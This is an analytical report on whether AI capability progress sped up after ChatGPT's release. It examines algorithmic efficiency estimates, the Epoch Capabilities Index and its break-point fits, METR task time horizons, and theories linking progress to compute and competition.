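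The experiments probably understate progress at the frontier, because they are too small to show the full benefit of methods that work best at scale, and because they leave out expert-written and synthetic data. They may overstate the benefit of selecting text carefully, which may matter less for a large model that has the capacity to learn from poor data too. The yearly steps are too noisy to show a break in the trend. One later recipe did worse than GPT-2's at the largest scale, and one later collection did worse than OpenWebText.

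Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI notes that DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of the compute. The apparent 33-fold gain in efficiency depends on leaving out the compute used to train the original. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from, so distillation raises catch-up estimates much more than frontier ones.

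The race gave anyone with an account access to the outputs of leading models, which may also have made distillation easier. But distillation explains low training costs better than it explains high density. Of the compressed models that Xiao and colleagues examined, only Gemma-2-9B had a higher density than the model it came from.

### Signs of a change in pace

The increase from 2.8x a year in data up to 2023 to 6x in more recent data is not clear evidence of an acceleration, because the intervals overlap and the two figures measure different things. The older study uses the loss on standard texts and covers only pretraining. The newer one uses benchmark scores, which also rise when developers improve post-training or choose data that resembles the tests.

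Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a similar comparison in a 2025 passage quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He wrote that his team had estimated efficiency gains of about 1.68x a year in 2020, that progress had probably "sped up significantly since", and that the rate might now be about 4x a year. The 2020 figure appears to come from OpenAI's study of image classifiers, which found a 44-fold gain between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7x a year. If so, some of the difference between the two rates comes from comparing image recognition with language models.

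*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the algorithms themselves are unlikely to have improved anywhere near 4x a year. It estimates that, apart from the transformer and Chinchilla's rule, better learning algorithms have brought a total gain of less than 10x since 2018, or around 30% a year. It suggests that Amodei may be counting work that keeps new chips running at full speed, whose effect is already included in the growth of compute.

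In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho, who worked on both the 2024 study and the benchmark paper, gives a best guess of 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. The estimate includes post-training, where Ho thinks progress may have sped up recently. A speed-up in post-training would fit the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 better than the release of ChatGPT.

New algorithms may even have contributed relatively little in the years just after ChatGPT. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Millidge describes 2022 to 2024 as largely a period of scaling up model size and data. In his view, large laboratories began adopting bigger changes only around 2025, such as DeepSeek's more compact way of storing earlier text in a model's memory. He sees algorithms starting to contribute more at that point than they had in the previous few years.

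## Scores on a broad index of benchmarks

Larger training runs and better methods should both make models more capable. On the broadest index of test scores, models began to improve faster in 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release. The top score hardly moved in the first year after the release.

### Why no single benchmark spans 2022

A benchmark can separate models only while they get some questions right and others wrong. Weak models all score near zero or the level of random guessing, and strong ones all score near 100%. Epoch AI finds that the best models tend to reach the top of a benchmark's range, or saturate it, within one to three years. Most models of 2021 would have scored near the bottom on a test hard enough to be useful in 2024, while tests that suited those earlier models no longer separate the best ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier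 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, so none of these three benchmarks can register much further improvement.

A benchmark becomes less precise well before a model scores 100% on it. In an example from *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4 places a model at 161.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, give or take 0.75 points. A score of 95% places it at 176, give or take 4 points.

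A public benchmark's questions and answers may also end up in the web text that developers train on, and later models can recall the answers instead of working them out. Some testers therefore keep questions or answers secret. Such tests now make up 60% of a rival index from the company Artificial Analysis, according to EconoTimes' *AI Index Update Bases 60% on Private Tests or Held-Out Answers* (2026).

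### How the index joins its tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks with item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare people who sat different exams. The version in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper that Google DeepMind funded and helped to write, predicts a model's score on a benchmark from three numbers:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

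C is the model's ability, and D is the benchmark's difficulty. α, the benchmark's discrimination, sets how steeply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If α is 1, a model should score 73% when its ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% at two units and 95% at three.

Suppose model X scores 50% on an old test and model Y scores 88%. On a newer, harder test, Y scores 12% and model Z scores 50%. If both tests have a discrimination of 1, Y is two units above X, and Z is two units above Y. Z is therefore four units above X, even though neither test suits both models, because Z would score 98% on the old one and X about 2% on the new one. The comparison is possible only because Y took both tests, and the size of the gap depends on the discrimination. If the newer test had a discrimination of 2, the same scores would put Z only one unit above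 Y.

Epoch AI estimates all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations together, choosing the values that best reproduce the known scores. It then rescales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Epoch AI calls absolute values meaningless by themselves, but treats a change in the slope of scores over time as a sign of faster or slower progress. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says the index keeps old benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K, which lets it reach further back in time.

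### A break in the spring of 2024

Epoch AI first looked for a change of pace in data from December 2021 to December 2025. Of the 149 models in that period, 17 set a new record when they came out. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines that meet at a break, tried 5,000 possible dates for the break and chose the one with the smallest errors, 8 April 2024. The top score rose 8.3 points a year before then and 15.5 points a year afterward.

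Adding the break lowers the BIC by 3.4 points compared with a single line, which is weak evidence for a break on the scale Lohn used for training compute. When Epoch AI resampled the 17 records, the version with a break had the lower BIC about 80% of the time. The later rate was 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one, and the 90% interval for the date of the break runs from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024. That interval starts three and a half months after ChatGPT's release, so the data don't entirely rule out a break soon after it.

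The scores give little support to a break at ChatGPT's release itself. Fitting the same 17 records with a break at 30 November 2022 gives a rise of 6.8 points a year before the release and 12.1 after it. But this fits so little better than a single line that its BIC is about 1.7 points worse, even with no penalty for searching for the break date.

One of the 17 records appears to have the wrong date. The data list Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.3 points in May 2024, but a later version of the index gives the May model 127.2 and an updated model from September 132.7. The finding holds if that record is replaced with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which would otherwise have set a record in June. The best break moves by a few weeks at most, and the two rates become about 8 and 16 points a year.

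In September 2026, Epoch AI split the records by type of model instead of searching for a date. The best non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-4.5 (February 2025). The best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year since the first one came out in September 2024.

The two analyses give different dates partly because only one allows the trend to jump. In that analysis, the line for reasoning models starts at 137.3 in September 2024, when the line for the older type of model is at about 132.6. The gap of 4.7 points equals almost nine months of progress at the earlier rate. The other analysis uses lines that have to meet, so its trend has to steepen sooner to reach the higher level.

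### The flat first year of the race

In both analyses, the faster period begins well over a year after ChatGPT's release. The comparison of 6 and 14 points a year uses only data from after that release. Whatever made progress faster in 2024 had not done so in the first year.

GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 127.6 in April 2024, a gain of only 1.4 points in almost 13 months. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, and Epoch AI finds that no later model has led for much more than three months. The scores are too uncertain to show exactly how slow progress was, since GPT-4's 90% interval is more than nine points wide. But they are hard to reconcile with a large acceleration at the frontier in 2023.

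OpenAI's competitors improved quickly over the same period. The best score on the list by a company other than OpenAI rose from 114.7 for Google's PaLM 2 in May 2023 to 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. The race may therefore have first narrowed the gap between companies rather than improved the best available model. A series of record scores alone would not show that narrowing.

### Four measures and eight curves

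The first break analysis compared only a straight line with a line that bends once, but progress could also have sped up gradually. Epoch AI therefore fitted eight curves to four measures of capability in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). In the formulas below, y is the score, t is the time since the first observation, and the other letters are constants to be estimated.

| Curve | Formula or rule | What it implies |
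|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Steady progress |
| Reasoning split | One line for each type of model | A jump, a new slope or both |
| Line with an optional break | BIC decides whether to add a break | A new slope from some date |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Slope rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Slope rises as a power of time |
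| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | Slope multiplies by a constant each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Score becomes infinite at a finite date |

The first measure was the Epoch Capabilities Index, with an added score for GPT-3.5 that extended it back to March 2022. The second was the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The third was a mathematics index that Epoch AI built from individual questions in FrontierMath, practice papers for a school competition, the hardest part of a benchmark called MATH, and results from MathArena. It used the same logistic formula as the Epoch Capabilities Index but applied it to each question instead of each benchmark. The fourth was an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code and are scored on how accurately the resulting programs classify data.

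Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. For the capabilities index, it first fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured the errors on all later data. It then added one observation at a time, refitting and measuring again, until the end of the series. The tests for the other measures started at different dates between January 2024 and January 2025. Epoch AI recorded the error for the next observation and for periods of 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It had decided in advance to rely mainly on the six-month error. Six months is long enough for a real forecast but short enough to leave a reasonable number of tests.

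Epoch AI also checked whether the ranking of the curves depended on a few models by leaving out one observation at a time or, in the daily series, a tenth of the data at a time. It counted any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials as one of the best. It describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

The capabilities index, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of faster progress. Separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions across the three. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. But several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The split also had the benefit of hindsight, because by 2026 the researchers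 already knew which kind of model had pulled ahead.

The three measures are also not fully independent. FrontierMath and the practice papers for the school competition are part of the capabilities index, so an unusual result on either would also affect the index. The three mostly cover mathematics and programming, areas where developers had set out to improve their models.

WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted them best. Epoch AI suggests that this is because recent training has not focused on the benchmark's conditions, in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. The lack of a speed-up on WeirdML is therefore weaker evidence than the speed-ups in the other three measures.

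### What reasoning models can explain

Reasoning models appeared around the time scores began rising faster, and the way they are trained could plausibly explain the change. Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. A computer can check the answer to a mathematics problem or test a program, so developers can train a model on vast numbers of attempts without paying people to grade them. Tasks without a clear right answer are harder to train on this way, and Epoch AI warns that progress on them may not have sped up as much.

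Automatic checking can't be the whole explanation, since a computer also scores WeirdML and progress there did not accelerate. The type of training task probably matters too. The gains also may not fully extend to ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the institute's standard for employees, including the two models at the top of its index. The test measured the models' performance at one point in time, so it can't show whether progress on office work has accelerated too, but it does show that a record score doesn't guarantee good performance on every job.

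Several changes came within the same few months of 2024, so their effects are hard to separate. Developers used more reinforcement learning after pretraining, models began to write out long chains of reasoning, and companies let them use more compute to answer each question. Epoch AI labels all these changes "reasoning" and acknowledges that the division between reasoning and non-reasoning models is not perfectly clean.

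Scores for non-reasoning models also began to rise faster. From GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the best non-reasoning score rose by 10 points, a rate of 11 points a year, after rising only 1.4 points in the previous 13 months. Epoch AI's average of 6 points a year combines these two periods. A change specific to reasoning models can't directly explain the faster period. It could have helped indirectly, if developers trained non-reasoning models with similar techniques or on the outputs of reasoning models, but larger training runs and better data may also have contributed. The earlier break date of April 2024 fits this broader speed-up better than it fits the release of the first reasoning models.

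The evidence for an acceleration in 2024 is stronger than the evidence for any single cause. Reasoning models are still the best explanation for the jump that September. The first of them, o1-mini, scored 136.6, and no non-reasoning model passed that score until GPT-4.5, five and a half months later.

### Almost no data from before ChatGPT

The index's most serious weakness for comparing the years before and after ChatGPT is that it has very little data from before the release. Only four of the 17 records in the first break analysis predate it: Gopher, GLaM, Megatron-Turing NLG and GPT-3.5, which all came out within 14 weeks, between December 2021 and March 2022. A line through these four would rise by dozens of points a year, but that slope reflects which models happened to have enough test results more than the pace of the whole field.

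The scores for these older models are also imprecise. Gopher's 90% interval runs from 82 to 110, and GPT-3.5's from 104 to 122. Epoch AI accepted as few as three benchmark results for older models instead of the usual four, although all those at the frontier had at least four. It normally leaves out models from before 2023 because noisy estimates could be misleading, and it left them out again in its September 2026 analysis.

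Epoch AI replies that its conclusions barely change without the early data. That is a good defense of the 2024 break, which rests on later models, but it doesn't help with 2022, because data from after ChatGPT can't show how fast the index was rising before it. The closest available figure is the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which was 7.2 points in the year to March 2023. ChatGPT came out midway through that period, but GPT-4 had finished training three months before ChatGPT's release, so the gain mostly reflects the earlier pace of progress. It is larger than the gain in the following year and about half the current yearly rate. With one pair of models and such wide intervals, this is only a rough comparison.

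### Units set by assumption

A slope is meaningful only if a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI says that, in theory, going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150, but this follows from the formula, not from an outside measurement. Under the logistic curve, a rise from 50% to 73% on a test is equal to a rise from 73% to 88%, and a different curve would weight them differently. The fit also assumes that benchmarks' curves differ only in position and steepness. If the harder tests of recent years have curves of another shape, the upper part of the scale could be stretched, which would make steady progress look like acceleration.

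The choice of tests could have a similar effect. Once reasoning models appeared, people had good reason to write tests that required long chains of reasoning. If such tests are more common at the upper end of the scale, the index gradually comes to measure what the newest models do best. The time horizon and the mathematics index could share this bias, and their agreement would then be weaker evidence than it seems.

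Given this objection, 14 points a year is not literally 2.3 times as much progress as 6 points a year. But the objection would explain away the acceleration only if gains in the upper part of the scale counted for more than twice as much as they should. Replacing the logistic curve with another reasonable S-shaped curve would probably change individual scores but not the broad trend, since models far apart on the scale would stay far apart.

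Comparisons of dates don't need equal units. The lead of five and a half months that o1-mini had over the older type of model would be the same on any scale that kept the models in the same order. The jump in September 2024 is therefore better established than the steeper slope after it. Even the shape of the trend depends on the scale. When the index was launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so steady progress on the index meant exponential growth in the time horizon.

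### A record of 174 and a new method

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, a new record, when it came out on 9 November 2026. Extending Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models to that date gives about 168, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174, so the record is at the top of the predicted range. Bogaart and colleagues say AI's growing contribution to AI research could be speeding up progress, but note that the score is only one data point.

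The comparison is also inexact because Epoch AI changed its method that month. It had previously estimated a single best score for each model and used resampling to find the uncertainty. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced the new version, which estimates a probability for every possible score. This allows direct comparisons between models. For instance, GPT-6 Astra has a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

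Saturated tests cause a problem for the formula because the logistic curve never reaches 100%. A perfect score would imply infinite ability unless the researchers first reduce it slightly. Treating it as 99% puts the model 4.6 units above the difficulty of a test with a discrimination of 1, while treating it as 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above. Tim H (2026) pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the new version depends on this choice. The problem affects the strongest models most, because they get the most perfect scores.

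Scores from before and after the change should therefore not be joined into one trend. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 points under the old method in June 2026, and Fable 5.2 scored 174 under the new method five months later. Comparing the two directly would suggest a rate of about 27 points a year, nearly twice the established rate. Bogaart and colleagues report that the new method changed the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. If it raised Fable 5.2's score by one point, the rate falls to about 25 points a year.

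## The length of tasks that models can complete

METR's time horizon series starts with GPT-2, released in February 2019, and goes back further than any other capability series that spans 2022. From 2019 to 2025, the length of tasks that the best models could complete doubled about every seven months, with faster growth since 2024. But only three of the measured models came out before ChatGPT, so the estimate of the earlier growth rate depends heavily on each of them.

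### Timing people and fitting a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) tested 13 frontier models on 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. For example, a person needs about three seconds to pick the shell script out of four file names, nine minutes to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and eight hours to speed up a trading program with custom code for graphics chips. METR paid skilled contractors to attempt most of the longer tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. Its own staff timed the 66 shortest tasks. The researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks rather than measured them.

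Each model attempted each task about eight times. The researchers then fitted a curve for each model:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Epoch Capabilities Index. If t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. On the curve through those two points, its chance of success is 33% for a two-hour task and 11% for an eight-hour one.

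METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work unattended, and that models are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The human times also come from people who were new to the problem. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a few real issues from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

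### The 2025 result

Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizons and found a doubling time of 212 days (95% interval 171 to 249), or growth of 3.3x a year. When they used only the longer tasks and models released from 2023 onward, the doubling time was 191 days. The two rates are within 11% of each other, so growth after ChatGPT seems to have only continued an old trend.

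The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the 191-day doubling time averages over two very different years. The fit included only two models from 2023, both versions of GPT-4, which could complete tasks of similar length. The 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 104 days on the full set of tasks, but that figure depends on which models and dates are included. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 for 2025.

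Errors in the human times probably matter less for the trend. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed attempts, small numbers of attempts and guessed durations. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. It remains untested whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, its recorded times for those tasks are too short, and recent horizons are longer than they appear.

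### How new tasks changed the growth rate

In January 2026 METR revised its task suite, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and changing 53, which left 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved to different testing software. The old figures below include models up to November 2025, so the overall doubling time is 196 days instead of 212.

| Period | Old suite | Revised suite | Growth per year, revised suite |
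|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6x |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9x |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x |

The top row could hardly have changed much, because METR reused the old scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of running them on the revised suite. The other rows changed because the estimates for older models fell while those for newer ones rose. On the old suite, GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) had a horizon of 8.5 minutes and GPT-5 (August 2025) had one of 138 minutes, a 16-fold rise in 21 months, or a doubling every 159 days. On the revised suite, their horizons are 3.6 and 214 minutes, a 59-fold rise, or a doubling every 109 days.

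METR attributes most of these shifts to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, and only a small part to the new software. It also re-measured only 14 of its 33 models, so the two trend lines since 2023 do not cover the same set. Still, a third of the apparent growth rate in the GPT-4 Turbo example depends on which programming tasks METR chose. The difference between 165 and 131 days is as large as many of the accelerations people look for in this series.

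METR (2026) then fixed a modelling mistake in March, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less. This reduces the measured growth, but only slightly, because a 20% cut is about a third of one doubling and the series has risen by more than six doublings since GPT-4.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4o

The horizon grew unevenly around the start of the race, which the overall average doesn't show. In METR's original data, the horizon was about 2 seconds for GPT-2, about 36 seconds for GPT-3.5, 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 and 9.2 minutes for GPT-4o. The doubling time between two models is the number of days between their releases divided by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of their horizons. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, for example, the horizon rose ninefold in 364 days, so the doubling time was 364 / log₂(9) = 115 days.

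| Stretch | Time between releases | Rise in horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3.5 | 37 months | 18x | 270 days |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 12 months | 9x | 115 days |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 14 months | 1.7x | 554 days |

Growth was fastest in the year that includes ChatGPT's release, but GPT-4 was already trained by then, so the race cannot explain most of that growth. In the first 14 months after GPT-4, during the race, growth was slower than in either earlier period. It then sped up sharply, with the time horizon on the old suite rising from 9.2 minutes for GPT-4o to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, a doubling every 113 days.

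None of the three rates in the table is very reliable. GPT-4's 95% interval on the old suite runs from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes. With GPT-3.5 fixed at 36 seconds, that interval alone gives a middle doubling time of anywhere from 89 to 177 days. Dating GPT-3.5 from ChatGPT's release instead of March 2022 would cut the table's middle estimate to 33 days. Kwa and colleagues could no longer access the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so they tested later models that OpenAI described as equivalent and gave them the original release dates. GPT-2 couldn't run as an agent, so they assigned it zero on every longer task.

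The type of task also changes at the one-minute mark. Tasks that take less time are single steps that METR's staff timed from the moment they had read the question. Nearly all the longer ones are small projects that contractors timed from start to finish. Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in success rates at that boundary. It falls between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so some of the ninefold rise may come from joining two kinds of test.

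Using GPT-4 as the only dividing point gives a steadier comparison. On the old suite, the horizon doubled every 203 days from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and every 172 days from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. With the revised scores for GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, those figures become 222 and 151 days. Growth after GPT-4 was faster by about a fifth on the old suite and about half with the revised scores, even though the later period includes the slow 14 months.

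A doubling may also not mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. It does over most of the range, but between about 2 and 30 minutes it barely rises. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

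GPT-4 and GPT-4o both lie in the easy range, so the small gain between them represents even less progress than the table suggests. The models of late 2024 then crossed the rest of that range quickly, which inflates any growth rate that starts in 2024. This can't explain the whole speed-up, though, because the horizon kept rising fast above that range. On the revised suite, it rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling every 113 days.

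### A break around April 2024

To find when the trend steepened, an independent analyst fitted the record-setting models on METR's chart with a single line and with two lines that meet at a break. The version with a break had the better BIC. The analyst then refitted it thousands of times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the models. The median break date was late April 2024, and half of the dates fell between late February and early May of that year. The 5th percentile was the start of January 2023, a month after ChatGPT's release, and the 95th was mid-May 2024.

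The median is two weeks from 8 April 2024, the best break date for the Epoch Capabilities Index. That is encouraging, though the two series cover many of the same models. The distribution is lopsided, with only about three weeks between the median and the 95th percentile, which falls at the release of GPT-4o. This narrow range probably reflects the gaps between releases more than how precisely the change can be dated. Removing a fifth of the models also doesn't account for errors in the remaining horizons, which METR (2026) puts at a factor of about two in each direction, so the real uncertainty must be wider than these percentiles.

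People who discussed the result disagreed about the cause. Training on human ratings came too early to explain the change, since OpenAI had used it in a model released at the start of 2022. Reasoning models fit the size of the change better, but here too the steeper line begins before the first of them and includes several models of the older type. Separate lines for each type of model, with no break date, also fit the data well, so the date alone does not settle the cause.

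Another suggestion was that developers had begun using reinforcement learning on checkable programming problems before they released any reasoning model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, was unusually good at software tasks for a non-reasoning model, and some people suspected at the time that such training was the reason. Others pointed to cleaner data with more code. Kwa and colleagues had offered a similar explanation in 2025, that developers were training models to take long sequences of actions and rewarding them for the outcome. They warned that this could be a one-time gain, after which growth would slow.

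All of these explanations concern how developers trained their models. None requires faster growth in training compute, which matters for a theory that links task length to training compute.

### Does the horizon follow compute?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue that the steady growth of the horizon from 2019 to 2025 came from the steady growth of compute. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute. With growth rates measured on a logarithmic scale,

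growth of horizon = k × (growth of training compute + growth of efficiency)

where k is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Next they assume that efficiency improves through experiments, and that experiments need compute more than they need researchers. Over time, efficiency then grows in proportion to the compute available for research. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of the total, both terms in the bracket follow research compute, and the equation becomes

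growth of horizon = c × growth of research compute

Both the horizon and compute had grown at roughly constant rates, so c had to be constant too. Halving compute growth would halve horizon growth. Under OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows around 2028, models would reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029.

The historical fit alone is weak evidence for this, because any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same years will look proportional, whether or not one causes the other. Whitfill and colleagues therefore compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose training methods were nearly the same throughout. The logarithm of the horizon rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after they corrected for models that were too small or too large for their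 training data. They do not call this result decisive, since it covers only two families, the line flattens somewhat at the top, and they inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks.

The faster recent trend is harder to explain by growth in compute. If training compute growing 5x a year doubled task length every 196 days, then with c unchanged, compute would have to grow 11x a year (5^(196/131)) to double it every 131 days, and 35x a year to double it every 89 days. Training compute has grown much more slowly than that. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose about 1.8-fold in 2025, or 2.7-fold in computing power if each dollar bought 1.49 times as much as the year before.

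Growth in the horizon sped up while growth in compute did not, so c cannot have stayed constant. A weaker form of the basic idea may still hold. If a unit of compute lengthens the horizon more when developers spend it on reinforcement learning than on pretraining, c would rise while they shift compute toward reinforcement learning and level off once the shift is over. The recent speed would then be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, put growth at about 10x a year, compared with 3x before 2024, and expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 for this reason.

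The theory also leaves out researchers' labor, some of which AI now supplies. METR published a study of Anthropic in early November 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the study found the company's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before (with an interval of roughly 1.3x to 3x), and attributed most of that increase to AI doing AI research. Whitfill and colleagues had said that their model would fail if AI's contribution to research became important. But that contribution can't explain a break in 2024, when models could complete only tasks of a few minutes to half an hour.

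### Horizons beyond 16 hours

METR can measure a horizon well only if it has many tasks of about that length, including some that the model fails. By 2026 it was running out of such tasks. *How to game the METR plot* had already objected that the progress of 2025 was in horizons of one to four hours, a range in which the original suite had 14 tasks. The revised suite has more long tasks, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more.

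This quickly became a problem, as Cotra (2026) shows in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March, after correcting its modelling mistake, METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours). In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

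An interval that wide makes it pointless to rank the latest models, but it affects the long-term trend less. The horizon doubled every 138 days between GPT-4, at a revised 3.5 minutes, and Opus 4.6, at 12 hours. The low end of Opus 4.6's interval would give a doubling time of 163 days and the high end 104 days, both shorter than the 222 days before GPT-4.

METR released a new task suite on 20 November 2026, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing an article in The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about 10x a year, so the predicted slowdown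 had not shown up in the headline rate. An increase from 12 hours in February to 40 in September would mean a doubling every four months, which is close to the reported rate, although the two values come from different suites. Most human times in the new suite are estimates.

Progress is harder to put on the same scale for tasks that call for judgment. METR's staff graded new AI evaluations designed by models and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

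The gap is larger still in everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data that OpenAI and Google had published about tasks their own employees give to models. At an 80% success rate, the horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Four months are too few to establish a rate, and companies did not collect such data before the race, so nobody can check whether horizons on real work grew faster after 2022.

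## Whether competition caused any of the change

Capital expenditure, release frequency and both capability series grew faster at some point after ChatGPT's release, while training compute shows no clear change. These findings don't establish whether competition had any effect. Other causes could explain the faster growth, and training compute might have slowed without competition. To measure the effect, we would need to know how each series would have grown without competition, which nobody can observe.

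### The money a straight line needs

The cost of the most prominent training runs grew about 3x a year both before and after GPT-4, but the dollar increases became much larger. Cost rose by $38 million from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and by $460 million, twelve times as much, from GPT-4 to Grok 4. A well-funded laboratory can treat the smaller increase as a research expense, but the larger one also requires a cluster worth billions of dollars, so whoever pays for it has to expect a return. Sustaining the 3x growth may therefore have required money that only competition attracted.

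In the theory of Whitfill and colleagues, growth in task length follows growth in compute. If compute would have grown half as fast without the race, task length would have doubled every 14 months instead of every seven, and risen sixfold over three years instead of 35-fold. Accounting for research staff, whose number grew 1.6x a year at OpenAI, changes the reduction in the growth rate only from 50% to about 45%. Even if the race had this effect, the actual trend would still be a straight line on a logarithmic chart. The theory has fitted the data less well since 2024, so these figures are only an illustration.

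In the online discussion of the study by Kwa and colleagues, one commenter was puzzled that task length had doubled about every seven months both before and after GPT-3.5, even though the early GPT models had come out at "a snail's pace by modern standards". The commenter asked why the world had invested in those models "just enough for them to fit into the same trend".

One commenter rejected the premise, replying that progress in 2024 had been roughly twice as fast as before, and that the change came only once Anthropic was competing with OpenAI and reasoning models had arrived. Another thought there was little to explain, because model size, compute, data and efficiency were all rising, so almost any chart of ability over time would rise too, especially one drawn "with a fat marker on a log plot".

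METR's later data support the first reply, since they also show faster growth from 2024. But that reply attributes the change to both competition and reasoning models, and their effects can't be distinguished by timing alone. The second reply explains why the trend line rises, but not why its slope would stay the same when far more money is invested.

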